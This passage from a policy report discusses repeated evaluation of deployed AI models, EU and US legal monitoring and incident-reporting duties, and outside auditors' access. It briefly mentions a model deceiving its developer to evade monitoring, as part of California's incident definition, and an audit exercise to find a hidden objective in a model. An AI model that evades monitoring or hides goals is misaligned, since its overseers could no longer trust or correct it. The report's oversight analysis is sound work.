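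In the two cases that Facchini could check, providers gave three months' notice before withdrawing a model. An evaluator who tests every quarter would get only one more scheduled reading in that time, so they should also run a test when notice is given. They should run the old and new models in the same week on the same questions, take at least two samples from each, and store all the answers. At the prices above, two extra readings of all five batteries on the old model would cost about $280. An operator can also replay a large sample of recent conversations through both models before the old one is withdrawn.

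After a provider retires a model, the evaluator can regrade its stored answers but cannot ask it new questions. A business that needs a longer series can run an open-weight model on its own servers and choose when to retire it.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to repeat the same measurement with the same method and publish the trend.

| Rules | When they apply | Main duties after release |
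|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Monitor the system under a written plan; report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Depend on the model's risk; a voluntary code gives the details |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents |
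| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents, as defined in California |

The AI Act requires "post-market monitoring" of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines this as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from a system's use to find out whether it needs immediate correction. Fixed probes and a stable grader would do this well, but a provider could also rely on complaints and a different test each year.

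An amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The amendment also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring. Providers still need a monitoring system and plan, but the European Commission will now issue guidance with an optional template by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. That guidance could recommend comparable measurements.

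Sources disagree somewhat about when the monitoring duty applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. The duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, which supports this reading. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

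Many older systems will be exempt from the duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they start to apply. A system that behaves differently only because its users have changed would presumably remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

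A general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so the rules for general-purpose models matter more for it. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a technical standard for these models and was directing developers to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Following the code doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the code's safety chapter agree to monitor those models after release and give outside evaluators access. They also agree to update their reports to the EU's AI Office on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates are the closest the code comes to a longitudinal duty, but it doesn't require developers to use the same questions and grader each time.

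The reporting duties cover individual events. For high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of a reportable incident also includes a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. California also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report for each new or substantially modified model.

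A slow decline could go unreported under all these rules. If sycophantic replies rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, thousands more people receive them, but there may be no single event that meets the definition of an incident.

The AI Office's powers could fill part of this gap. Since the 2026 amendment, the Office has supervised AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as their underlying model, with some exceptions. It can order these companies to provide access to their systems and to keep data and documents, and it can appoint outside auditors. It could use these powers to compare a system's behaviour over several years, but the law doesn't require it to. The regulation doesn't specify whether an order to keep "data and documents" could cover the weights of a retired model.

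### How much access outsiders should have

The main argument for wider access is that outsiders currently have to trust companies to test themselves. Attendees at NIST's workshops questioned whether anyone should rely on internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are common. Access also affects what evaluators can find. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, and the team without access to its training data failed. One team's failure is limited evidence, and a hidden objective is harder to find than a rise in harmful replies. But an auditor who sees a change and can't look for its cause has the same problem.

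Developers have several reasons to limit access. Users haven't agreed to let strangers read their conversations, and business customers may have contracts that forbid it. Disclosing how filters work could help people evade them. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and avoid giving evidence to people who might sue them. Withholding such evidence protects the company more than its users, and some attendees complained that organisations hold back information that would be useful to society but embarrassing to them.

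Privacy is a strong reason to withhold conversations but not to withhold most of the change register. The date and hash of a new system prompt contain no personal data, and the hash doesn't reveal the wording. The developer could also give longer notice of retirements and let auditors use old versions for a few extra months without compromising users' privacy, though it would have to pay to keep those versions running. These measures would let outsiders date many of the changes they now have to guess at.

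To evaluate real traffic, an auditor could supply the grader and sampling rules while the developer runs them on its own servers. The auditor would receive only counts, margins of error and the share of traffic left out. To check that the developer runs the grader properly, the auditor could use ordinary accounts to hold a few hundred conversations that the grader should flag, then ask how many it flagged on those accounts.
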